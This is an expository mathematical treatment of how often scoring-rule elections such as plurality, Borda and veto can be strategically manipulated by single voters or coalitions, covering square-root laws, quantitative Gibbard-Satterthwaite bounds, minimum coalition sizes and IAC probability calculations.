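One ballot can change the result only if the winner is barely ahead, and under IC narrow leads become less likely as the electorate grows. Under plurality with three candidates, each ballot adds one vote to a's lead over b with probability one third, subtracts one with probability one third, and otherwise leaves the lead unchanged. The variance of the lead is 2/3 per ballot, so its standard deviation after n ballots is √(2n/3), or 10 votes for 150 voters.

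In a large electorate, a's lead over b follows a normal curve, so the probability that it takes any particular value near zero is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. With 150 voters this is 0.04. If officials break ties by lot, one voter may be able to gain when a and b are level or when either is one vote ahead. These three cases have a total probability of 0.12. The third candidate trails both of them about half the time, which leaves 0.06. Three pairs of candidates could be in front, so the estimate is three times this, or 18 per cent. The exact figure is 16.8 per cent.

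Under Borda, the same reasoning works in steps of half a point, the most that one lie can change the gap between two candidates. The gap has a standard deviation of √(2n) steps, or 17.3 for 150 voters, so the estimate is 10.4 per cent. The exact rate is 10.1 per cent. Veto's exact rate is 14.1 per cent, lower than plurality's, although the two should be similar. A manipulator under veto gives a point to her last choice, which can make the manipulation fail in a close three-way race. Such races become rarer in larger electorates, and the difference between veto and plurality shrinks.

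The rate is thus proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the electorate halves it. For plurality, the estimate falls from 18 per cent with 150 voters to 7 per cent with 1,000, 2.2 per cent with 10,000 and 0.2 per cent with a million. A fixed tie-breaking order lowers the rate by a third. If a beats b on ties, one voter can change the result when the two are level or b is one vote ahead, but not when a is one vote ahead. This fits a remark by Aleskerov and colleagues that alphabetical tie-breaking understates the manipulability of most rules.

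### Proofs of the square-root law

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) surveys a series of partial results. In the 1970s Pazner and Wesley proved that the chance that one voter can manipulate plurality goes to zero as the electorate grows, and Peleg proved the same for a class of rules that includes every scoring rule. Nitzan found in 1985 that the rate eventually declines under both Borda and plurality. Slinko proved upper and lower bounds of order 1/√n for plurality. Baharad and Neeman showed that the rate is at most of order 1/√n for every scoring rule, even if voters' preferences have small local correlations. But nobody had a matching lower bound for scoring rules other than plurality, so the true rate might have fallen much faster.

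Xia supplied the missing bound and extended it to groups. The probability that some group of at most B voters can profitably manipulate is of order

min(B/√n, 1).

This means the ratio of the probability to this expression stays between two positive constants. The result assumes IC, a fixed number of candidates (at least three), a fixed tie-breaking order, whole-number scores and an electorate above some minimum size. Requiring whole-number scores excludes few rules of interest, because rescaling turns any vector of fractions into whole numbers.

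For B = 1 the formula gives the single-voter law. For larger groups, each extra voter adds roughly the same amount to the probability until the group has about √n members, when success is no longer rare. With a million voters, success stops being rare for groups in the thousands or even the hundreds. Xia's result doesn't give percentages because its constants are unspecified, and in the general theorem behind it they may grow exponentially with the number of candidates.

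Xia also considered groups that want to elect the candidate with the lowest truthful score. For any scoring rule except veto, and for groups above some fixed size, the probability that this is possible is of order min(B/√n, 1)^(m − 1), where m is the number of candidates. The exponent is m − 1 because all the candidates must be nearly level, which requires m − 1 gaps to be small at once. With four candidates, a hundredfold increase in the electorate cuts the chance that a group of fixed size can manipulate by a factor of ten, but cuts its chance of electing the last-placed candidate by a factor of a thousand. Under veto, no group can elect that candidate, because of the limit on below-average candidates described earlier.

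The square root arises because IC assumes that all candidates are equally popular. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) proves that, when voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, the gaps between scores in a large electorate are almost always of order √n or of order n. The larger gaps arise when the distribution favours one candidate. For example, if 10,000 voters each choose a with probability 40 per cent, b with 35 per cent and c with 25 per cent, a leads b by 500 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 86. A single ballot can then decide a plurality election with a probability of around one in a billion.

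IAC lies between these extremes. Under IAC, the gaps between candidates' scores grow in proportion to n, but no candidate is the favourite in advance, so a lead of one vote has a probability of order 1/n. With 150 voters, Pritchard and Wilson's single-voter rates under IAC are 2.9 per cent for plurality, 2.0 per cent for Borda and 4.2 per cent for veto, between a sixth and a third of the rates under IC.

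### The chance for a particular voter

The rates so far are the chance that at least one voter can gain. A particular voter can gain only if they also have the right ranking. As shown earlier, when a narrowly leads b and c is well behind, only voters with the ranking cba can gain under plurality, and only those with cba or bac can gain under Borda. Under IC, about a sixth of voters have each ranking, so when the race is close enough for one ballot to matter, about one voter in six can gain under plurality and about one in three under Borda.

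This reverses the comparison between the two rules. With 10,000 voters and a fixed tie-breaking order, the normal approximation gives these figures:

| | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Some voter can gain | 1.5% | 0.85% |
| A given voter can gain | 0.24% | 0.28% |

A single Borda ballot can shift the gap by less, relative to the gap's usual size, so elections in which someone can gain by voting untruthfully are rarer. But in those elections, twice as many voters can gain.

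The same holds across all three-candidate scoring rules (1, λ, 0). Voting bca shifts the gap between a and b by 1 − λ if the voter's true ranking is cba, and by λ if it is bac. The chance that *some* voter can gain depends on the larger of these shifts, which is smallest at λ = 1/2, the Borda rule. The chance that a *given* voter can gain depends on their sum, which is always 1, and on how widely the gap varies. The variance per ballot, (1 + λ² + (1 − λ)²)/3, is also smallest at λ = 1/2. In large electorates under IC, Borda therefore gives the lowest chance that some voter can gain but the highest chance that a given voter can. An official who wants no one to regret voting truthfully would thus rank the rules in the opposite order from a voter deciding whether to vote strategically.

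The given voter's figure still assumes that she finds a lie that helps her. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) drop this assumption too in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*. They define a voter's manipulation power as the probability, in a random profile, that she gains by replacing her true ranking with a random one. Under plurality with three candidates, a cba voter who can gain does so with two of the six rankings, bac and bca, so her manipulation power is a third of the chance that she can gain at all.

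### Could another rule do much better?

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some profile is manipulable, and with four candidates and 1,000 voters there are about 10¹³⁸⁰ profiles. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some rule, unlike plurality or Borda, might be manipulable so rarely that it wouldn't matter in practice.

A rule that is almost a dictatorship, following one voter in all but a handful of profiles, may have very few opportunities for manipulation. Quantitative versions of the theorem therefore use a distance, ε, which is the share of profiles whose winner we would have to change to turn the rule into one of the excluded kinds. They then give a lower bound on the manipulation rate under IC in terms of ε.

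Friedgut and colleagues showed that, with three candidates, if a rule is at least ε away from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, the voters' manipulation powers add up to at least a constant times ε⁶. If the rule also treats the candidates alike, the bound improves to a constant times ε². So for fixed ε, the average voter's manipulation power falls no faster than 1/n. Under plurality, each voter's power is of order 1/√n, well above this lower bound.

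The proof examines how a third candidate, c, affects the choice between a and b. Suppose we fix how every voter ranks a against b and move c around on the ballots at random. If this often switches the winner between a and b, there must be many profitable lies, because voters can produce such switches by moving c. If it rarely does, we can treat the rule's choice between each pair of candidates as nearly independent of the third, and combine these choices into a collective ranking with few cycles. Arrow's theorem says that only dictatorial or otherwise degenerate methods can rank every pair independently and never produce a cycle. Quantitative versions of the theorem show that methods with few cycles are close to these degenerate ones, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is at least ε away from them.

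Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a bound for four or more candidates. They consider rules that treat the candidates alike and are at least ε away from any rule that depends on a single voter. With n voters and q candidates, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

ε² / (10⁴ n³ q³⁰).

Their proof treats each profile as a point, joined to every profile that differs from it on one ballot and coloured according to its winner. Because the rule is far from a dictatorship, many links join a profile that elects a to one that elects b, and many others join one that elects c to one that elects d. The proof draws a path from each a-b link to each c-d link. Somewhere along each path, profiles of at least three colours must lie close together, and the original Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then implies that there is a manipulable profile there. Only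 a limited number of paths can lead to the same manipulable profile, so there must be many such profiles.

The bound is very cautious. With four candidates and 1,000 voters, n³ is 10⁹ and q³⁰ is about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, so the bound is 8.7 × 10⁻³² times ε². For plurality, ε is a little under three quarters, because one voter's ballot helps very little in predicting the winner, and the bound guarantees a rate of about 5 × 10⁻³². Under the normal approximation, the actual rate for plurality is about 6.5 per cent, some thirty orders of magnitude higher.

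Isaksson and colleagues also prove a cruder bound, ε² / (2n³q⁶(q!)²), which is much stronger here. For the same election it guarantees a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶, still more than fourteen orders of magnitude below plurality's. The factorial weakens this bound as candidates are added, but the refined bound is stronger only when there are 20 or more.

Both bounds require the rule to treat candidates alike, which a scoring rule with a fixed tie-breaking order doesn't do. Breaking ties according to one designated voter's ballot solves that problem but no longer treats the voters alike. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement. They measure ε as the distance from the rules that truly cannot be manipulated, and their bound, for k candidates, is

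ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶).

With four candidates and 1,000 voters, this bound is at most about 10⁻³⁴⁰. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them.

These numbers are useless as estimates for any actual scoring rule, where Xia's result replaces them, but they apply to every rule that treats the candidates alike and stays well away from dictatorship. For a fixed number of candidates and a fixed ε, doubling the number of voters cuts the share of manipulable profiles guaranteed by Isaksson and colleagues by at most a factor of eight. So no rule of this kind can make manipulable profiles exponentially rare as voters are added.

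The theorems also weaken the hope that elections are protected because useful lies are hard to compute. Isaksson and colleagues show that a randomly chosen voter who shuffles four neighbouring candidates on her ballot at random will gain with probability at least ε² / (10⁹ n⁴ q³⁴). A program that can look up the winner for any set of ballots could therefore find such lies by trial and error, and the number of trials grows only polynomially with the numbers of voters and candidates. Friedgut and colleagues point out that most voters may still have no useful lie, or none they can find, because the guarantee concerns a voter picked at random and a few voters could account for all of it.

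Every theorem of this kind needs an assumption about voters, because for any rule with some non-manipulable profiles, a voter model that gives all its weight to those profiles makes the manipulation rate zero.

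## How many voters must act together to change the result?

One ballot rarely changes the result of a large election, but a fairly small group of voters often can. A profile's minimum coalition size is the smallest number of voters who can profitably manipulate the result together. Pritchard and Wilson worked out how this number is distributed under IC in large electorates. They reduced a search over every possible group to a calculation that needs only the scores of the winner a and the runner-up b.

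### Reducing the search to two scores

Suppose a group wants to elect a losing candidate t. Its members should all rank t first, as noted earlier, but the group still has to decide how many members to recruit from each true ranking and how many copies of each false ballot to cast. Pritchard and Wilson write this as an integer program, a minimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers. It minimises the number of recruits under four conditions:

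- every recruit truly prefers t to a
- the group casts as many ballots as it has members
- after the false ballots replace the true ones, no candidate has a higher score than t
- the group recruits no more voters with a given ranking than the electorate contains

With four candidates, there are 18 unknowns for each target: one for each of the 12 true rankings and one for each of the six false ballots. The program counts a tie as success, which makes no difference in the limit.

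In a small election, there may be no voters of the type needed to elect the runner-up. Pritchard and Wilson give a Borda example in which two voters rank acb, two abc, three bca and one cab, so a scores 4½, b 4 and c 3½. Only the three bca voters prefer b to a, and they already rank b first and a last. Voters who ranked cba or bac could help b, but there are none. The three bca voters can elect c instead if they all vote cba.

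In a large electorate under IC, many voters hold each ranking. With 10,000 voters and three candidates, about 1,667 voters hold each ranking, while the candidates' scores typically differ by tens of points. Pritchard and Wilson prove that ignoring both the limited supply of voters with each ranking and the need for whole numbers almost never changes the minimum coalition size by more than a constant that depends only on the rule.

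If the supply of voters with each true ranking is unlimited, electing b never takes more voters than electing another candidate. In any plan that elects another candidate, we can swap that candidate's name with b's on every true ranking and false ballot. Because b starts with at least as many points as that candidate, the swapped plan elects b with the same number of voters.

The group also needs only voters who rank b directly above a. As shown earlier, they are the most useful recruits, so they can replace any others without weakening the group. Let zᵢ be the number of recruits who truly rank b in place i and a in place i+1. Write |a| and |b| for the two truthful scores and A for the average score of all the candidates. The problem is then to minimise z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ₋₁ subject to

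Σ (1 − wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁) zᵢ ≥ |a| − |b|

Σ (1 − wᵢ) zᵢ ≥ A − |b|

with no zᵢ negative. The upper inequality lets b catch up with a, and its coefficients are the shifts calculated earlier for a voter who ranks b first and a last. In the lower one, each recruit adds 1 − wᵢ points to b, which has to reach the average score to win. Remarkably, these two conditions are enough. The group has so much freedom in choosing its recruits and filling the middle places of their ballots that it can keep every third candidate from overtaking b.

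Every linear minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, its dual, with the same optimal value and one unknown for each constraint. Here the dual has two unknowns, u and v, however many candidates there are. It maximises

u(|a| − A) + v(A − |b|)

subject to wᵢ₊₁u + (1 − wᵢ)v ≤ 1 for each i from 1 to m − 1, and 0 ≤ u ≤ v.

We can interpret u and v as values in voters per point, where u applies to lowering a towards the average and v to raising b towards it. The constraints ensure that no recruit's contribution is worth more than one voter. They depend only on the score vector, so we can find the corners of the permitted region once for each rule and then use them with the scores from any election.

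Under plurality, the constraints reduce to 0 ≤ u ≤ v ≤ 1. The best corner is u = v = 1, which gives a coalition of about |a| − |b| voters. The same holds for k-approval with k up to m − 2. Under Borda, the best corner is u = v = (m − 1)/(m − 2), so the group needs

(m − 1)/(m − 2) × (|a| − |b|)

voters. That is twice the lead with three candidates and one and a half times the lead with four. The factor is above 1 because a Borda voter who ranks b directly above a can shift the gap between them by only (m − 2)/(m − 1) of a point.

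### An election with 10,000 voters

Under IC, the candidates' scores spread around their average by amounts proportional to √n. Let G be the gap between the largest and second-largest of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Pritchard and Wilson show that, as n grows, the minimum coalition size divided by √n approaches the distribution of

- √(k(m − k) / (m(m − 1))) × G under k-approval, for k up to m − 2
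- √(m(m + 1)/12) / (m − 2) × G under Borda

With three candidates, the factor is 0.577 for plurality and exactly 1 for Borda, and G has a mean of 3/(2√π), or 0.846. For 10,000 voters, √n is 100, so the mean coalition size is 0.577 × 0.846 × 100 = 49 voters under plurality and 1 × 0.846 × 100 = 85 under Borda. Pritchard and Slinko's *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition* gives matching values of 0.488√n for plurality and 0.846√n for Borda.

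The table adds the spread around these means, calculated from the distribution of G.

| Three candidates, 10,000 voters, IC | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of a over b, in points | 49 | 42 |
| Largest shift from one recruit | 1 | ½ |
| Average minimum coalition | 49 | 85 |
| Enough in a tenth of elections | 7 | 12 |
| Enough in half of elections | 40 | 69 |
| Enough in nine tenths of elections | 104 | 180 |

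The average lead is smaller under Borda, but each additional voter in the group changes it by only half as much, so the group has to be larger. Under either rule, fewer than 2 per cent of the voters are enough to change the result in nine elections out of ten.

The values vary widely around their means, and in a real election a group might also need an extra member or two because of rounding and ties. More importantly, the figures depend on IC, which makes the candidates about equally popular. Pritchard and Wilson chose it partly because it produces close elections, where manipulation is easiest. They also assume, as is usual, that everyone outside the group votes truthfully.

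Chamberlin's earlier simulations gave smaller average coalition sizes than the limit formulas. For three candidates and 1,000 voters, the simulated averages were 12.4 for plurality and 15.4 for Borda, compared with 15.4 and 26.8 from the formulas. Chamberlin averaged only over the profiles that were manipulable under all four rules in the study, about 30 per cent of the total. Pritchard and Slinko suggest that such profiles are easier to manipulate than most, which would explain the difference.

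### Veto: a small coalition or none

Under veto, the dual's constraints limit u to 1 but leave v unbounded. If b's score is below the average, the maximum is infinite, which agrees with the earlier result that no coalition can elect a below-average candidate. If b's score is at least the average, the coalition needs |a| − |b| voters, as under plurality.

With three candidates, the runner-up is the middle candidate. In the limit, its score is as likely to be above the average as below it, because the normal distribution is symmetric. Hence, under veto, about half of all IC profiles are safe from coalitions of any size. Kim and Roush proved that under every other scoring rule, the share of coalitionally manipulable profiles under IC tends to 1 as the electorate grows.

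Two elections with 10,000 voters illustrate the difference. The average veto score is 6,667, and a leads with 6,720 points in both.

- If b has 6,690 and c has 6,590, then 31 voters who rank bac can elect b by putting a last. They leave a with 6,689 points and c with 6,621.
- If b has 6,650 and c has 6,630, the bac voters must take at least 70 points from a, and veto gives all of them to c. That lifts c to 6,700, ahead of b.

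In the other half of the profiles, however, manipulating veto takes few voters on average. When b is above average with three candidates, it tends to be close to a, and the average coalition is only 0.26√n, or 26 voters out of 10,000. A rule that resists large groups well can therefore still be vulnerable to small ones. In Pritchard and Wilson's curves, plurality and veto are about equally exposed to groups of fewer than 0.25√n voters, and Borda is less exposed. At 2√n voters, plurality and Borda are manipulable in nearly every profile and veto in only about half.

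Pritchard and Wilson say that one rule dominates another if, for every group size, groups up to that size have no better chance of manipulating the first rule than the second. Borda and veto both dominate plurality. No rule dominates veto, and none dominates Borda when there are three or four candidates, but the ranking changes with five or more.

### Why the average size can mislead

Pritchard and Slinko set out to compare scoring rules by the average size of the smallest coalition that can change the result, with a larger average counting in a rule's favor because larger coalitions are harder to assemble. They found that this measure breaks down for rules close to veto.

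Suppose 10,000 voters use the rule (1, 0.9, 0) and give a 6,400 points, b 6,320 and c 6,280, for an average of 6,333. A bac voter who votes bca moves 0.9 points from a to c. Such votes quickly erase a's lead over b, but they soon put c in front. To prevent this, the group must also include cba voters who vote bca, each of whom moves only 0.1 points from c to b. The smallest group has about 74 bac voters and 133 cba voters, who together bring all three candidates to the average. Overcoming a lead of 80 points therefore takes more than 200 voters.

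As the second-place score approaches 1, each cba voter contributes less, and the average coalition size in a large electorate grows without limit. At veto itself, cba voters contribute nothing, so the profiles that required huge coalitions become impossible to manipulate. The average excludes those profiles and drops back to a modest number. By this measure, rules keep improving as they approach veto but no rule is best, which Pritchard and Slinko call an absurd conclusion.

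They propose a different measure, the threshold coalition size, which is a's lead divided by the most that one voter can reduce it. It ignores the risk that a third candidate wins, so it is a lower bound on the true size. For plurality, Borda and k-approval with k up to m − 2, the average threshold size and the average true size agree in large electorates under IC. For three or four candidates, Borda has the largest average threshold size of all scoring rules.

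### Exact figures for smaller electorates

The limit formulas treat voters as divisible, so they can be badly wrong for a committee. The exact single-voter rates given earlier come from a program by Pritchard and Wilson that goes through the possible ways to divide the voters among the six rankings and finds, for each, the smallest group that can gain by voting untruthfully.

In one of their examples, a manipulation fails because ballots cannot be divided. Under the rule (1, ¾, 0), three voters rank bac, one acb and one cab, so a has 4 points, b has 3 and c has 1¾. If one of the bac voters votes bca, a still wins with 3¼ points to 3 for b and 2½ for c. If two do so, a falls to 2½, but c rises to 3¼ and wins. If ballots could be divided, one and a third false ballots would be just enough to bring b level with a.

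For ten voters under IC, the exact probabilities that a group of the given size or smaller can manipulate are as follows.

| Group size | Plurality | Borda | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.4% | 32.5% | 35.4% |
| 2 | 49.8% | 47.9% | 43.4% |
| 3 | 52.2% | 57.1% | 44.4% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 59.8% | 44.4% |

Under plurality, a single voter can manipulate most of the profiles that can be manipulated at all. Borda is less vulnerable to individuals but becomes the most vulnerable rule once groups of three can form. In every case Pritchard and Wilson examined, allowing groups larger than half the electorate created no new opportunities for manipulation.

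With 150 voters, the order of the rules also depends on the voter model.

| Voter model and rule | Up to 10 voters | Up to 20 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC, plurality | 81.9% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| IC, Borda | 59.1% | 87.4% | 99.6% |
| IC, veto | 40.8% | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| IAC, plurality | 15.7% | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| IAC, Borda | 13.7% | 25.4% | 47.5% |
| IAC, veto | 24.8% | 39.6% | 50.4% |

The limit formulas are already quite accurate here, giving 81 per cent for plurality and 57 per cent for Borda for groups of up to ten under IC. Veto converges more slowly to its limit of one half. With 150 voters, the runner-up has exactly the average score in about a fifth of profiles. In those profiles manipulation fails because it leads to a three-way tie, as in the earlier six-voter example.

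Leads are usually larger under IAC, so the probability under IAC keeps rising as the group grows. Pritchard and Wilson expect the average size of the minimum coalition under IAC to be proportional to n, not √n.

### The transition at √n

Xia's bound, described earlier, depends on how the size of the group compares with √n but leaves the constants open. For plurality with three candidates under IC, the normal approximation supplies them. It gives these probabilities that some group of at most the stated size can manipulate:

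| Group size | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 89% | 14% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 89% |

An electorate a hundred times larger needs a group ten times larger for the same chance of success.

Computer scientists have studied this transition for a slightly different problem. They fix the group in advance, let its members cast any ballots they like, and ask whom they can elect, whether or not the members prefer the new winner. In this setting, Procaccia and Rosenschein's *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* proves results for all scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates.

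If the group grows more slowly than √n, the probability that it can affect the result goes to zero. This assumes that voters choose independently and that each voter's ballot leaves some minimum uncertainty about the difference between any two candidates' points, but voters can draw from different distributions. The proof extends the earlier single-voter argument about narrow leads, showing that the chance of a lead small enough for k voters to overcome is at most of order k/√n.

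If the group grows faster than √n but remains a vanishing share of the electorate, its power depends on whether two or more candidates tie for the highest expected score. Procaccia and Rosenschein assume here that voters draw their ballots from the same distribution. If there is such a tie, the group can almost certainly elect whichever of the tied candidates it wants. If a single candidate has the highest expected score, the group almost certainly cannot stop that candidate from winning. In the earlier plurality example, where a has 40 per cent support and b has 35 per cent, a would lead by an average of 50,000 votes among a million voters. A group of 5,000 would almost certainly be unable to change that result, even though it is five times √n.

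*Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, by Xia and Conitzer, extends the threshold to a much broader class of rules, in which each ballot adds to a list of scores and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. The class includes almost every commonly studied voting rule. Under some assumptions about the distribution of votes, the probability that a group of order nᵖ with p below ½ can manipulate the result is at most of order nᵖ⁻¹ᐟ². For larger groups, according to *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009), Xia and Conitzer identify conditions under which the group can easily make any candidate win.

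These results do not cover groups of about √n voters. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2018), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, studied groups of c√n voters for a fixed c. They assume that voters draw rankings independently from one distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability, and that every candidate keeps some minimum chance of winning. For generalized scoring rules, the limiting probability that the group can change the result lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every positive c and varies smoothly with c, so there is no critical size at which a group suddenly becomes powerful. The same is true of the probability that the group can elect any candidate it likes.

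Many computational problems have their hardest cases near a sharp threshold, while problems with smooth transitions are often easy. Mossel and colleagues therefore take the smooth transition here as evidence, though not proof, that computing a manipulation isn't unusually hard for groups of about √n voters.

They also give a formula for a c large enough that a group can elect any candidate with a chosen probability. For IC, three candidates and a probability of 90 per cent, the formula gives c of about 386. With 10,000 voters, that means a group of 38,600, nearly four times the electorate. Under plurality, about 170 voters would be enough, because the first and last candidates are rarely more than 170 votes apart. The formula shows that a sufficient c exists for a very wide class of rules, but it doesn't give a useful estimate for any particular one.

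### The cost of coordination

The minimum coalition size is calculated as if someone could pick the right voters and tell each of them how to vote. Reyhani, Pritchard and Wilson, in *A New Measure of Manipulability of Voting Rules*, list the work involved: discovering voters' preferences, persuading them to join, calculating how each should vote and making sure they do it. If members have to negotiate in secret, pair by pair, the amount of communication grows roughly with the square of the group's size. A group of 49 has 1,176 pairs, and one of 85 has 3,570.

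To measure how hard it is to find coalition members, Reyhani and colleagues imagine an organiser who knows how many voters hold each ranking but not which ones. The organiser interviews voters at random until those interviewed include a coalition that can change the result. In one example, six voters rank cab and two rank bac, and two voters are enough to change the result under either veto or the rule (1, ⅔, 0). Under veto, any two of the six cab voters can do it, so the organiser needs 2.6 interviews on average. Under (1, ⅔, 0), the organiser must find both bac voters, which takes six interviews on average.

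In the 10,000-voter election, changing the result takes more voters under Borda than under plurality, but finding them takes fewer interviews. As shown earlier, about one voter in six can help b under plurality and about one in three under Borda. Finding the 49 helpers needed under plurality therefore takes about 290 interviews, while finding the 85 needed under Borda takes about 250.

Both numbers are still proportional to √n, and Reyhani and colleagues expect this to hold for scoring rules under IC. It need not hold in other electorates. Suppose a leads b by 100 votes under plurality, and only 200 of the 10,000 voters prefer b to a but rank neither first. The minimum coalition is about 100 voters, but the organiser would have to interview about 5,000 people to find that many.

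Too many false ballots can do as much harm as too few. Extra votes for b do the group no harm under plurality, but under Borda a voter who buries a gives points to another candidate. In the 10,000-voter election, about 1,667 voters rank bac. If all of them acted on their own and voted bca, c would gain about 830 points. On average c trails b by only about 42, so these voters would almost certainly elect their last choice. Pritchard and Slinko give a six-voter example in which two voters rank abc, none ranks acb, and one holds each of the other four rankings. Under Borda, b wins with 3½ points to 3 for a and 2½ for c. If one of the abc voters buries b by voting acb, all three candidates tie. If both do, c wins with 3½ points, which is worse for both of them than the truthful result.

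## How often can a group of any size gain with three candidates?

If there is no limit on the size of the group, the manipulation rate is the chance that some losing candidate would win if everyone who prefers that candidate to the winner cooperated. In a large electorate with three candidates, whether this is possible depends only on the share of voters who hold each of the six rankings. Under IC, the rate tends to 100 per cent for every scoring rule except veto. Under IAC, it tends to 29.17 per cent for plurality, 50.25 per cent for Borda and 51.85 per cent for veto.

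### The conditions under plurality

Let p(abc) be the share of voters with the ranking abc, and likewise for the other five rankings. Let A, B and C be the shares of voters who rank a, b and c first, so A = p(abc) + p(acb). Suppose that a wins, b comes second and c comes third.

The voters who prefer b to a hold bac, bca or cba. Those with bac and bca already vote for b, so only the cba voters have anything to change. If they all vote for b, c keeps only p(cab). Candidate b was already ahead of c, so b wins if

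B + p(cba) > A.

The voters who prefer c to a hold cab, cba or bca, and among these only the bca voters have anything to change. If they all vote for c, b keeps only p(bac), which is less than a's share. So c wins if

C + p(bca) > A.

Some group can manipulate the profile exactly when at least one of these inequalities holds. If a has more than half the first places, neither can hold, because B and C together are smaller than A.

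In the simplified Florida election, Bush has 49 per cent of first places, Gore 40 and Nader 11. Gore can win only if more than nine of Nader's 11 points come from voters who prefer Gore to Bush, and Nader can win only if more than 38 of Gore's 40 points come from voters who prefer Nader to Bush.

Sometimes a group can gain only by electing the candidate in third place. Pritchard and Wilson give an example in which four voters rank abc, three bca and two cab. The cab voters prefer a to b, so they have no reason to switch to b. But if the three bca voters vote for c, c beats a by five votes to four.

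### The conditions for other scoring rules

Under the rule (1, λ, 0), the group must also decide what to do with its second places. Suppose it wants to elect t, and call the other losing candidate r. Let K be the group's share of the electorate. All its members rank t first. Outside the group, only atr voters give t any points, so t's score per voter is

T = K + λp(atr).

The members still have λK points to divide between a and r. Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy show that in a large electorate the members can elect t exactly when t leads both rivals before they assign these points and the two leads add up to more than λK. Moyouwou and Tchantcho (2017) had already found the same conditions in *Asymptotic vulnerability of positional voting rules to coalitional manipulation*.

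The requirement on the two leads has a simpler form. Each ballot gives out 1 + λ points in all, so the leads are large enough exactly when

T > (1 + λ)/3.

t must finish above the average score. Under plurality this condition is redundant, because t has to beat a, whose share is at least a third. Under veto, it is the same as the earlier condition that t's truthful score must be above the average.

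With few voters, these conditions are necessary but not always sufficient, because ballots cannot be divided. The earlier five-voter election under (1, ¾, 0) meets them, but no group can elect b.

### Why the rate tends to 100 per cent under IC

Under IC, the share of voters with each ranking approaches one sixth as the electorate grows. The manipulation rate then depends on whether the conditions hold when the shares are nearly equal.

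When all six shares are one sixth, the group that wants b contains half the voters. If they all rank b first, b's score per voter is 1/2 + λ/6. This exceeds what a gets from everyone else by 1/6, whatever the value of λ, and exceeds the average score by (1 − λ)/6, which is positive for every rule except veto. The chance that the shares stray far enough from one sixth to break either condition falls exponentially with the number of voters, so under every rule except veto the rate at which a group can gain approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast.

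For veto, the margin over the average is exactly zero, so the runner-up falls above or below the average by chance, and the rate tends to one half, as shown earlier.

For rules close to veto, the margin is small and it takes more voters for the rate to approach its limit. Under (1, 0.9, 0), the margin is one sixtieth of a point per voter. With 150 voters, the margin is only 2.5 points, and 83 per cent of profiles are manipulable by some group. With 10,000 voters, the margin is 167 points, while b's score with the group's support has a standard deviation of about 46 points, so almost every profile is manipulable.

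Kim and Roush (1996), in *Statistical manipulatability of social choice functions*, also considered all rules that treat voters alike and candidates alike. They showed that with three candidates, in the limit of many voters, the largest share of profiles that such a rule can make safe from every coalition is strictly between 0 and 1. That share is at least one half, because half of all profiles are safe under veto.

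### Turning the IAC rate into a volume

The six shares are never negative and add up to 1, so their possible combinations form a five-dimensional simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. In a large electorate, IAC makes every point of this simplex equally likely, so the manipulation rate is the fraction of its volume in which the inequalities hold.

It is enough to study the case in which a wins, b comes second and c third, since the other five orders give the same result. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, eliminate one share, because it is fixed by the other five, which leaves a simplex with a volume of 1/120. Within it, let R_b and R_c be the regions where a group can elect b and c. The manipulation rate is then

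6 × 120 × (vol R_b + vol R_c − vol(R_b ∩ R_c)).

The subtraction removes the profiles that would otherwise count twice because groups can elect either b or c.

Under IAC, the proportion of c's supporters who rank b second and the proportion of b's supporters who rank c second are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of each other and of A, B and C. Under plurality, if a has less than half the first places, b's supporters and helpers fall short with probability (A − B)/C, and c's fall short with probability (A − C)/B. The profile is safe if both fall short, so its probability of being safe is the product of the two. With the Florida shares, the probabilities are 9/11 and 38/40, which gives a 78 per cent chance that no group can manipulate.

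The next step is to average over the first-place shares. Their probability density is 120ABC, because each candidate's share is itself divided between two rankings. Multiplying by the two probabilities cancels B and C, and the six possible orders of the candidates contribute a factor of 6. The share of profiles that are safe even though nobody has a majority is therefore

720 ∫ A(A − B)(A − C) = 7/48,

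where the integral covers all shares with ½ > A > B > C. Some candidate has a majority in another 9/16 of profiles, and all of these are safe too. That leaves

1 − 9/16 − 7/48 = 7/24,

or 29.17 per cent. Among profiles in which no candidate has a majority, exactly two thirds are manipulable.

The same approach works for veto. Let x be the share of voters who rank the runner-up b last and y the share who rank a last, so y < x. For b to be above the average, x must be less than one third. This happens in 50/81 of profiles, or 61.7 per cent. The bac voters must also make up a share of more than x − y, so that moving a to last place puts a behind b. They are too few in about one profile in ten. Integrating over the remaining cases gives

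360 ∫ x³(1 − 2x) dx = 14/27,

with x running from 0 to 1/3. That is 51.85 per cent.

The shapes for Borda are much more complicated. Wilson and Pritchard used software that calculates volumes exactly and found a limit of 132,953/264,600, or about 50.25 per cent.

### Who benefits

Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy give separate figures for manipulation in favour of the second and third candidates. The last column follows from the others.

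| Rule | Some group can manipulate | A group can elect b | A group can elect c | Groups can elect either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 29.17% | 24.65% | 15.63% | 11.1% |
| Borda | 50.25% | 47.71% | 9.71% | 7.2% |
| Veto | 51.85% | 51.85% | 0% | 0% |

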